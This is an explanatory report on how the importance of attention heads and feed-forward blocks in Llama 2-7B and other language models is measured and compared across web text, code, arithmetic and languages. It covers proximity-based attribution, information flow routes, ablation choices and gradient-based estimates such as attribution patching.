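# How the importance of attention heads and feed-forward blocks differs between general text, code and other domains in large language models

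## What an importance profile is

An importance profile is a list of numbers, one for each attention head and each feed-forward block in a large language model, that records how much each part matters when the model processes one kind of text. Researchers compute separate profiles for kinds of text such as web pages, source code, arithmetic, Russian and Spanish, then compare them entry by entry. A head that scores near zero on web text and high on code may handle code, depending on what the score measures. Different scores measure quite different properties.

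The running example is Llama 2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Its weights are open to download, which researchers need because they compute a profile from the activations inside a model rather than its answers.

### Inside the model

Llama 2-7B is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the tokenizer splits every number into single digits, so "217" takes three tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

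Each token enters the model as a vector, a row of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B largely inherits its architecture from its predecessor. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists that predecessor's dimensions as vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 layers, and 32 attention heads in each layer. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) lists the same counts of layers and heads for Llama 2-7B itself.

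Each token position has a vector that runs from the first layer to the last, and each layer changes it only by adding to it, twice. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this vector the "residual stream" and describes the whole architecture in terms of it.

The attention heads come first. A head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. For the token at position $i$ it computes a weight for every position up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted combination of what it finds there:

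$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^{l,h}_{i,j}\; x_j\, W^{l,h}_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters layer $l$, $a^{l,h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to that position, and $W^{l,h}_{OV}$ is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines what the head copies and in what form. The attention weights change with every text, but some heads put most of their weight on the token just before the current one, whatever the text is about.

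The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, comes next. It expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, called neurons, applies a non-linear function to them, and projects the result back to 4,096 numbers. *Attention Satisfies* notes that the feed-forward update for a token uses only that token's representation, so information moves between positions only through attention.

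After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a raw score for each possible next token. Since every part of the model has only ever added to the stream, that final vector is a plain sum (leaving aside some rescaling):

$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{\text{token}} + \sum_{l=1}^{32}\sum_{h=1}^{32} \text{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{32} \text{FFN}^{l}$$

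This sum has 1,057 terms: the token's own starting vector, 1,024 head outputs and 32 feed-forward outputs. Defining a part's importance as its share of the sum would miss its effect on the layers above, which take its output as part of their input. A head in layer 2 may contribute almost nothing directly to the final vector and still change what the next thirty layers do with the text. The architecture does not determine a single definition of importance, and researchers have proposed several.

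### From scores to a profile

In this report, a component is one attention head or one whole feed-forward block. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one block, so its profile has 1,056 entries. The length varies with the model. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) range from 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) to 1,188 (Qwen3 4B).

The components in an importance profile differ in size. Based on the published dimensions, one feed-forward block in Llama 2-7B has roughly 64 times as many parameters as one attention head. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) observe that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than heads, which they expect because a head is a small part of an attention block, while the feed-forward block is kept whole. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a feed-forward block is more interesting than a head.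 Comparing the same component across two domains avoids this problem.

An importance score is a number saying how much a component matters for a prediction, under a stated method. There are two broad families of method. Attribution computes scores from the model's own activations or gradients while it runs undisturbed. Ablation removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to an average, and measures what changes. If $s(c,p)$ is the score of component $c$ at token position $p$, and $D$ is the collection of positions in a domain's texts, then the component's entry in the profile is the average

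$$I_D(c) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} s(c,p)$$

and the profile of the domain is the vector $(I_D(c_1), \dots, I_D(c_{1056}))$. Ferrando and Voita build their vectors in this way. At each position they add up a head's contributions from all earlier positions to get one number per head, and they append one number per feed-forward block. Some ablation scores skip the token level. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, score a head by how far accuracy on a whole benchmark falls without it, and they score heads only, so their list for a model of the same shape would have 1,024 entries.

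In this literature, a domain is a dataset. Ferrando and Voita use 1,000 sentences from C4, a filtered crawl of the web, as general text, and a sample of the same size from a public collection of source files as code. A profile describes the model on the sample used, so any claim about code in general is an inference.

A profile also reflects the abilities of the particular model it describes. Llama 2-7B averaged 16.8% on two standard programming benchmarks and 14.6% on two mathematical ones when Touvron and colleagues tested it. Its code profile therefore describes a model that predicts the next token of existing programs but seldom writes a correct program. Attribution still works on such a model, but a score based on lost accuracy does not, because a model that solves few problems has little accuracy to lose.

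### Active, necessary, sufficient, specific

Ferrando and Voita describe components as domain-specific because they score high on one domain and low elsewhere. Bair and colleagues describe heads as task-specific because removing them damages one task and largely spares the others. The word is the same and the evidence is not. It helps to separate four claims about a component, or a set of components, and a domain:

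- *Active*: it scores high on the domain's texts while the model runs normally. Example: some heads of Llama 2-7B score high on source code and low on web text.
- *Necessary*: performance on the domain falls when a researcher removes it. Example: removing just two heads from Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, cost it about 35 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- *Sufficient*: it supports the performance with the rest removed. Example, a negative one: when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.
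- *Specific*: removing it harms this domain more than others. Example: removing the top five mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B cost 40.6 points on GSM8K and 1.0 point on the average of four general benchmarks.

None of the first three implies another. An active component can be unnecessary because a second one does the same thing, or because later layers compensate when it is removed, an effect Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair. A component in an early layer can be necessary but score low on any measure that counts only its direct contribution to the output.

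A component can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Bair and colleagues found a head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B whose removal lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. They call such heads universal. If they had tested it on mathematics alone, it would have looked specific to mathematics. Li and Subramani make the same point about whole circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Most of the circuits they extracted at the level of heads and blocks passed a test of necessity, yet removing one task's circuit hurt that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did.

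Whether heads are necessary also depends on how they are removed. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets heads to zero and limits its conclusion to that kind of removal. A large drop in performance is evidence that the model needs the heads when removal means switching them off completely, which is harsher than replacing their output with its average.

Importance can also be negative. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing a small set of heads can significantly improve a model's performance on a given task. A score that records only the size of an effect will rank these heads as important, like the heads the model depends on, so it matters whether a profile keeps the sign.

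### Where the question came from

Research on head importance began in machine translation, with the suspicion that transformers had more heads than they needed. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The heads with recognisable, specialised roles were the last to be pruned.

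In the same year, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English–French model, only eight changed the score significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. The other 88 could not necessarily all be removed together, because a head can be redundant when all the others are present but not once some of them are gone. When they pruned heads cumulatively from across the model, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of those in BERT (an early language model from Google), before performance dropped sharply.

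Michel and colleagues also tested whether the same heads stay important when the data changes, by repeating the single-head removals on a second test set from outside the original domain. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the most influential heads tended to matter on both. This was an early but narrow test of how head importance varies by domain, because the task, either translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, was the same on both sets.

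Researchers then turned to explaining single behaviours through activation patching. They replace one component's output with the output it produces on a contrasting sentence and measure how the prediction changes. The method suits narrow templates, such as a sentence about Mary and John in which the model must supply the right name. It is much harder to apply to a page of Python, because someone has to design the contrasting text and each component tested requires another run of the model.

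Ferrando and Voita replaced patching with an attribution method that needs one forward pass per text and no contrasting example. This let them score all of Llama 2-7B's components on web text, code, arithmetic and four natural languages, and compare the averages. The heads that stood out on one domain were often among the lowest scorers on general text. Their comparison measured the components' activity, while larger studies in 2026 tested the effect of removing components. Bair and colleagues covered six models, and Li and Subramani covered five.

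People use these scores for different purposes, which depend on different claims being true. Someone pruning a model wants to know which components are unnecessary. Michel and colleagues sped up BERT by as much as 17.5% by deleting half its heads. In interpretability research, which studies how models compute their outputs, a high score is mostly useful for deciding where to look next. For example, Bair and colleagues point out that an earlier study had already examined the two heads behind the 35-point loss on GSM8K, and found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Locating a capability in order to edit or remove it is the most demanding use, because editing a component that is necessary for that capability but not specific to it will damage other capabilities too.

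### The choices behind a profile

Four decisions determine the numbers in an importance profile and how they are reported. The first is which texts to use to represent the domain. A code sample with many comments contains a lot of English, so some of what looks like a response to code may be a response to prose.

The scoring method matters at least as much. Li and Subramani ran two attribution methods on the same models and tasks and found circuits that overlapped only a little. Two profiles of the same domain can therefore differ even when neither contains an error.

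The next step is to average each component's scores across tokens. A component that scores 0.5 on one token in ten and zero on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.05 on every token, though the first may respond to something specific, such as an opening bracket, while the second may not. Li and Subramani test this property separately as consistency, which means that the same components recur from one example of a task to the next.

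The last element is the threshold, the rule for which components count as important. Few papers print all 1,056 scores. Most plot or list only the components above the threshold, so a component just below it in one domain and just above it in another will appear to switch on, even if its two scores barely differ.

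## Scoring components from a single forward pass

Ferrando and Voita score the components of Llama 2-7B from one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model over a text. They compute no gradients and save only the vectors the model produces during the run. Wherever the model adds several vectors together, they calculate each vector's share of the sum.

### Splitting the sums

Every layer adds to the residual stream twice, so there are two sums to split at each token position. The second is short. If $x^A_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after the attention heads have written to it, the feed-forward block adds one more vector:

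$$x^{l}_i = x^A_i + \text{FFN}(x^A_i)$$

The first sum is much longer, because Ferrando and Voita split each head's output by the token it came from. The piece that head $h$ copies from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$z^{h}_{i,j} = a^{h}_{i,j}\; x_j\, L\, W^{h}_{OV}$$

This is one term from the formula for a head's output, with a matrix $L$ added. The matrix $W^h_{OV}$ combines the head's value matrix, which shrinks the vector from 4,096 numbers to 128, with the head's slice of the output matrix, which expands it back to 4,096. Standard code joins the short vectors from all 32 heads and multiplies them by the whole output matrix, but multiplying each head's vector by its own slice and adding the results gives the same output.

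$L$ stands for the rescaling that the model applies to the stream's vectors before they enter each block. According to the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, Llama 2 divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. That divisor depends on the vector, so the rescaling isn't a matrix multiplication. Ferrando and Voita hold the divisor fixed at its value in that run, which makes the rescaling a matrix multiplication.

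The pieces then add up to the real vector:

$$x^{A}_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{32}\sum_{j \le i} z^{h}_{i,j}$$

For the hundredth token of a text, this sum has 3,200 terms from the heads, plus the vector $x_i$ that was already in the stream.

The split also treats the attention weights as constants, although they depend on the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$. An earlier component can therefore affect a head's output by changing how much the head attends to each token. The terms in the sum represent what the head copied from each token, but none of them captures this effect on the attention weights.

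### Closeness to the sum

The simplest way to rank the pieces would be by attention weight. But a head's weights sum to one even when the vectors it copies are tiny, so a weight of 0.9 can accompany a negligible update. Ranking the pieces by length fixes that problem but ignores direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed using each vector's distance from the sum instead, and Ferrando and Voita adopt their formula. For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

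$$\text{proximity}(z_k, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y \rVert_1\big)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_k, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_k, y)}{\sum_{m'} \text{proximity}(z_{m'}, y)}$$

The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The zero vector has a proximity of zero, so a piece scores above zero only if it is closer to the sum than the zero vector is.

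Take four vectors that sum to $y = (4,2)$, which has an L1 length of 6:

| Vector | Distance to $y$ | 6 minus distance | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 = (4,1)$ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5/7 |
| $z_2 = (1,0)$ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| $z_3 = (0,1)$ | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| $z_4 = (-1,0)$ | 7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three vectors all have length 1, so a ranking by length would tie them. Proximity separates $z_4$ from the others because $z_4$ points away from the sum, which gives it a negative value that the formula clips to zero. Removing $z_4$ would still change the sum to $(5,2)$, a change as large as removing $z_2$ would cause.

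Clipping each of a head's pieces before adding them up can give the head a score above zero even when the pieces cancel. Suppose $z_2$ and $z_4$ come from the same head, one copied from an early token and the other from a later one. They cancel, so removing the head would not change the stream at this point, but its score is still 1/7. A component that does change the sum can also score zero.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà gave two reasons for the design. First, token vectors tend to point in similar directions, while the pieces that make them up are more spread out, so a measure must account for each piece's direction. Second, a few entries of the vectors are disproportionately large, and they dominate the Euclidean norm, which squares every entry, but not the L1 norm.

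The L1 norm also has a drawback, because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all four vectors in the table by 45 degrees preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but changes the importances to 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0. The axes of the residual stream are somewhat arbitrary, since the matrices that write to it and read from it could absorb a rotation. The exact importances therefore partly reflect the coordinates the model happened to learn, but code and web text can still be compared within one model because the axes are the same for both.

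The formula also has some experimental support. In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues used it to score the input tokens of BERT and two related models. They deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the predicted probability fell. They also kept only the top tokens and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Their scores did better than gradient-based ones on every model and dataset they tried. But they combined all heads before scoring and multiplied the scores across layers to reach the input. Ferrando and Voita use only the single-step formula and apply it to separate heads in a different kind of model. The earlier tests give a reason to try the formula there, but they do not establish that a high-scoring head matters to Llama 2-7B.

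In practice the calculation takes little compute. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) released software that saves the residual stream before and after each block, the block outputs, the attention weights and the per-token pieces, then computes all the importances from those. They tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The software displays a map of a head's contributions beside its map of attention weights. The contribution map can be much emptier because its entries sum to the head's importance rather than to one.

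### Shares of different totals

Because the scores at each addition are shares that sum to one, a component's score can fall when another component writes more. Suppose $z_2$ in the table grows from $(1,0)$ to $(3,0)$, making the sum $(6,2)$. The vector $z_1$ hasn't changed and its proximity is still 5, but its importance drops from 5/7 to 5/9. So a head that scores lower on code than on web text may be writing the same vector on both.

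The residual connection also receives a share of the importance, because the vector already in the stream is one of the terms in each sum. The larger that vector is, the less any given update counts. A profile lists only the components, so the entries for one layer do not add up to a fixed total. In some cases the residual connection accounts for nearly all of the importance. Ferrando and Voita found that at the first full stop in a text, the heads and feed-forward blocks of Llama 2-7B score close to zero in all but the first and last few layers, and the vector passes through the model almost unchanged.

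A head's score is its share of a total that includes the residual and all 32 heads in its layer, while a feed-forward block's score is its share of a total that includes only the residual and the block itself. If all the terms were equal, a head would score 1/33 and a feed-forward block 1/2. This difference is the main reason feed-forward scores are higher, and it has nothing to do with what the blocks compute.

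Rescaling one set of scores would not fix the mismatch, because the ratio between head scores and feed-forward scores varies with how much the heads' outputs in a layer oppose each other, which can change from text to text. Suppose the stream moves from $(4,2)$ to $(5,2)$. If a feed-forward block causes this by writing $(1,0)$, the block scores 1/7. If two heads cause it by writing $(3,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, the first scores 1/3 and the second scores 0. The stream changes by the same amount in both cases, but attention's total score is more than twice the feed-forward block's. Opposing outputs from neurons cancel inside a feed-forward block before the formula applies, but each head has its own terms in the sum, and the formula clips the opposing ones to zero. A list that ranks all 1,056 components together therefore mixes two different quantities.

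### Tracing a prediction back

So far each score concerns one addition in one layer. To connect the scores to a prediction, Ferrando and Voita treat the forward pass as a graph. Its nodes are the successive states of the residual stream at each position, and its edges are the vectors that flow into them. Their algorithm starts at the top and works down:

1. Take the final vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token.
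2. Compute the importance of every edge that leads into it.
3. Keep the edges above a threshold $\tau$ (0.04 in one of their GPT-2 examples), along with the nodes those edges come from.
4. Do the same for each node added, until there are none left to process.

The remaining edges are the "information flow routes" of the paper's title. For attention, Ferrando and Voita first discard the head pieces below $\tau$ and rescale the rest, then add up the pieces that connect the same two positions through different heads. They noticed no significant difference from this extra step.

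The algorithm keeps an edge if it contributes enough to the node directly above it, however little that node contributes to the prediction. A chain of ten edges that each score 0.05 would survive a threshold of 0.04, although the product of their scores is less than one in ten trillion. The 2022 method multiplied scores across layers, so it did track how influence fades along a path.

For the domain profiles, Ferrando and Voita skip this tracing and score every component, whether or not it lies on a route to the prediction. Each entry in a profile is therefore the component's average share of the residual stream at the point where its output is added. The calculation does not use the token the model predicts.

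Ferrando and Voita checked the routes on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, a task for which Wang and colleagues had already found the circuit by activation patching. The model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

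Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for many such sentences and counted how often each head appeared on them. The heads from the patching circuit were among the most frequent, but several heads outside the circuit also appeared on almost every route. Ferrando and Voita then ran sentences with three different names, none repeated, and subtracted the head frequencies for these sentences from the original ones. The extra heads dropped out, which suggests that they do general work the model needs for both kinds of sentence. Heads that copy from the previous token also dropped out, although Wang and colleagues had included them in the circuit.

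This is encouraging, but the evidence is a plot of frequencies that does not quantify the overlap. Agreement with a known circuit is also a weaker test than it seems. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits found by several methods and reported that high overlap does not always mean a circuit is faithful (able to reproduce the model's behaviour without the rest of the model).

Speed is the method's clearest advantage. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds for a batch of 50 sentences, while ACDC, an algorithm that automates patching by testing edges in turn, needed 8 minutes on one GPU according to its paper. That makes the method about 100 times faster than ACDC, but it saves far less time compared with a gradient-based approximation that covers every edge in two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) described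 that approximation a year before Ferrando and Voita's paper appeared at a conference. The method's more lasting benefit is that it needs no contrasting text.

### The argument with patching

Ferrando and Voita call patching fragile, as well as less convenient than their method. Their main example is a second GPT-2 task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had located the heads involved by patching in activations from a contrasting sentence whose first year ended in "01".

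When Ferrando and Voita computed routes for the "01" sentences, all the heads that were important for the original task were still important. They explain that the model still has to compare numbers, because a war that began in 1701 cannot have ended in 1700. With "00" as the starting year, every ending is allowed, and the same heads became less important. They conclude that patching results depend on the choice of template, and that even a seemingly minor choice can change them.

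The example is weaker than it first appears, because the frequencies come from the paper's own method and the paper does not repeat the patching experiment with "00". Both findings about "01" could also be correct, because a head can be equally active on two sentences and still write different information, such as "greater than 32" on one and "greater than 01" on the other. An importance score can then be the same for both sentences, even though patching changes the answer by replacing one output with the other.

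Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, accept that results depend on the contrasting prompt and treat this as the point of the technique. A positive result identifies activations that deal with the difference between two prompts, so the researcher picks a contrasting prompt that differs in the respect they want to study. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a contrasting prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark, while an Italian translation locates the parts that store the language. In the Mary and John task, changing a name, swapping the names' positions and removing the repetition each test for something different. On this view, the "01" and "00" templates also test for different things, so there is no reason to expect the same result from both. The dependence becomes a problem when someone reports a result without saying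 what it tested for.

Ferrando and Voita also object that patching every edge takes a lot of compute and can trigger the self-repair described earlier, in which later components compensate for a disrupted one. Attribution avoids self-repair because it disrupts nothing, but it also can't show whether another component would have taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda agree that backup heads can make an important head look minor under patching, but they cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving the original effect smaller but still visible.

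The more serious problem for attribution is that a component's closeness to the sum does not measure its effect on the output. This is clearest for components that work by subtraction. Tufanov and colleagues show an example from OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, in which feed-forward neurons in layer 5 suppress the current input token. A head or block whose whole output ran against the residual stream in this way would, like $z_4$, score zero but possibly have a large effect on the next-token prediction. In principle, a component could also score high but have little effect, if it wrote a large vector in the direction of the stream that no later layer used.

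Other scores connect to the output more directly. Direct logit attribution, which the primer describes, multiplies a component's output by the vector for a particular next token:

$$\text{DLA}(c, w) = f^c(x)\, W_{U}[:,w]$$

Here $f^c(x)$ is what component $c$ writes at the last position, and $W_U[:,w]$ is the column for token $w$ in the matrix that turns the final vector into raw scores. This method also needs only a forward pass, and it keeps the sign, so a component that lowers the chance of a token gets a negative number. But it covers only the direct contribution. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) instead uses Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. This intervention brings back some of the computation that Ferrando and Voita wanted to avoid.

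A public benchmark tests circuit-finding methods by building circuits of increasing size from each method's ranking of components and measuring how faithfully they reproduce the model's behaviour (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists the results for Llama 3.1, where zero is perfect and higher is worse. Information flow routes score between 0.22 and 0.83 depending on the task, with an average of 0.59. The two best attribution methods on the benchmark both use gradients. The tests use set tasks rather than running text, so their results are less direct evidence about domain profiles.

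## Scoring components by removing them

Ablation measures a component's effect on the model's output directly. Bair and colleagues write the importance of head $h$ for a task $T$ as a difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta_h T = \text{Acc}_T(M) - \text{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $M \setminus \{h\}$ is the model without head $h$. A negative value means the model does better without it.

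The same subtraction works for loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) sets each head to zero and records the change in perplexity, a standard way of expressing average loss per token. Loss is useful for web pages and source files because they contain no questions to mark right or wrong.

Continuous measures like loss also detect effects too small to change an answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that read both images and text, and removed heads that favour an answer from stored knowledge over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 such heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those examples, removing any one head alone did not. Single removals, which would not affect accuracy on those examples, still reduced the margin in favour of the stored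 answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component means replacing its output with something else, even if that is a row of zeros. There are four common choices, and they measure different things:

| Replacement | What the change in performance reflects |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the component writes, including any part that never varies |
| The component's own average over many texts | The part of its output that varies |
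| The average of the other heads in the layer | What distinguishes the head from its neighbours |
| The component's output on another text | Whatever differs between the two texts |

Suppose a head writes $(5,0)$ on half of all tokens and $(5,2)$ on the rest. Only the second number carries information about the text. Mean ablation replaces each output with the average, $(5,1)$, which removes the information and keeps the 5. Zeroing also removes the 5, which the later layers received on every token during training. Their inputs are now unlike any from training, and performance may collapse for that reason alone. The high importance score that zeroing then gives the head is correct in that the model depends on the 5, but it doesn't show that the head has a particular function.

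A domain profile also depends on which texts supply the average that replaces a head's output. Averaging over source code keeps anything the head writes on all code, such as a signal that the text is code, while averaging over web pages removes that signal. The same head could therefore look unimportant for code when the average comes from source code, but important when it comes from web pages.

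Replacing a head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer is similar to zeroing it. If the outputs of the other 31 heads in a layer of Llama 2-7B sum to $S$, the replacement adds $S/31$, and the layer's total becomes $\tfrac{32}{31}S$. Zeroing the head and scaling the others up by about 3% would give the same result. This applies to head outputs after they are projected to vectors of 4,096 numbers. Before that projection, each head's 128 numbers have their own axes, so averaging them across heads has no clear meaning.

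Replacing a head's output with its output on another text gives the model a vector that the head really produces. But that vector carries information from the other text, so performance can fall because of this incorrect information as well as the loss of the original output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a single scale. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and studied neurons that help the model judge which is which. If $m$ is the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one, then replacing the activation with the value $v$ is a dose of

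$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the neuron's value with its value from the other statement. Natural activations lie between −1 and 1.

If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, far beyond the value that normally indicates a falsehood. On the false statement the dose is +4, so zeroing makes the neuron's signal four times as strong instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response of later neurons is roughly linear in the dose within the natural range and levels off beyond a full swap. A zero ablation at a dose of −4 is therefore weak evidence of what the neuron does at ordinary values.

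For the mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the heads and replacing them with their averages had similar effects. Zeroing the top five lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3, while the loss on the general benchmarks was the same. However, Bair and colleagues had chosen those heads by zeroing, so the comparison doesn't show that a search based on averages would find the same ones. The comparison also leaves out the universal heads, where zeroing produced the strangest behaviour. With one of them zeroed, the model answered programming problems with strings of backticks, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a skill.

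### Estimating removals from gradients

Measuring every component of Llama 2-7B this way takes 1,056 ablated runs per text. Gradients can be used to estimate the same effects from a single backward pass. The pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every internal value, meaning how fast the loss would change if that value moved slightly, and this slope is used to estimate the effect of removing a component entirely. These scores are a form of attribution because the model stays intact, but they estimate the result of an ablation.

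Michel and colleagues introduced an early version for attention heads in 2019. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $\xi_h$, which is 1 in normal use and 0 when the head is off, and scored the head by the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to its gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

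$\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. They found the absolute value crucial because, without it, the score of a head that helps on some texts and harms on others could average out to zero. With it, the score no longer shows whether a head helps or harms. They also rescaled the scores within each layer, so the published scores can't be compared directly across layers. Pruning heads in order of this estimate preserved more of the models' performance than pruning them in order of the measured effects of single removals.

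Attribution patching extends the idea to any replacement. If $a$ is a component's normal output, $a'$ is the replacement, and $M(a)$ now stands for some score read from the model's output, then

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Setting $a'$ to zero and using the loss as the score gives the slope from Michel and colleagues, apart from the sign and the absolute value. Edge attribution patching applies the formula to the connection between an earlier component $u$ and a later one $v$. It takes the difference in what $u$ writes and the slope at the input of $v$:

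$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot \nabla_{v} M$$

A single slope describes the model only near its normal state. The integrated-gradients form averages the slope over $S$ steps on the way from the normal outputs to the replacements:

$$\text{score}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{v} M\Big|_{a + \frac{k}{S}(a' - a)}$$

Each step changes the outputs of all components together, so $S$ passes are enough to score every component. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that these scores mix a component's own effect with its interactions with others. Changing one head at a time avoids this and recovers the head's exact effect if the steps are small enough. With ten steps, this method takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, which they estimate at about 25 days of GPU time for one task.

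Relevance patching, from 2025, keeps the difference $\delta$ but replaces the slope with a coefficient $r_a$, giving the score $r_a \cdot \delta$. The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing the output score among the inputs of each operation in turn. Some of these rules smooth over the non-linear steps that make raw gradients unreliable. Zhang and Wang list relevance patching among the methods that improve circuit discovery, but leave it out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity.

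Researchers can also learn the gates. Causal Head Gating, another method from 2025, lets each head's gate take any value between 0 and 1 and trains all the gates together while the model's weights stay fixed. In outline, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(x; g)\big] + \lambda R(g)$$

where $g$ is the list of gates, $R$ is a small penalty that pushes them open in one training run and closed in another, and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the penalty. A gate that stays open under pressure to close belongs to a head that helps the task. One that closes under pressure to open belongs to a head that gets in the way, and one that follows the pressure both times belongs to a head the task doesn't need. Joint training matters when two heads do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but a penalty for open gates can close one of them and leave the other open.

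### When the estimates fail

An estimate from slopes goes wrong when the model's response curves between the normal output and the replacement. Zhang and Wang split the true effect $\Delta$ accordingly:

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The correction adds the second term, which requires only the product $H\delta$. Another backward pass computes this product without constructing the full matrix. The whole calculation took a little under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

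Earlier corrections were based on the curvature at the component itself, for example in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature arises as the change passes through the rest of the network. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

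The clearest case is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated tokens in the Mary and John task. Patching it directly gave an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have missed it. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which ranked it 12th. Across all heads, the estimates identified 90% of the true top ten after the correction, up from 80%.

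The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the kind of component. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its median error was 5.4% for attention heads and 45.6% for feed-forward blocks. The correction lowered these to 0.5% and 15.7%. Zhang and Wang replaced one token or swapped names in short prompts, and the errors might differ on running text. Even so, a gradient-based ranking of heads and blocks together is probably much less reliable for the blocks.

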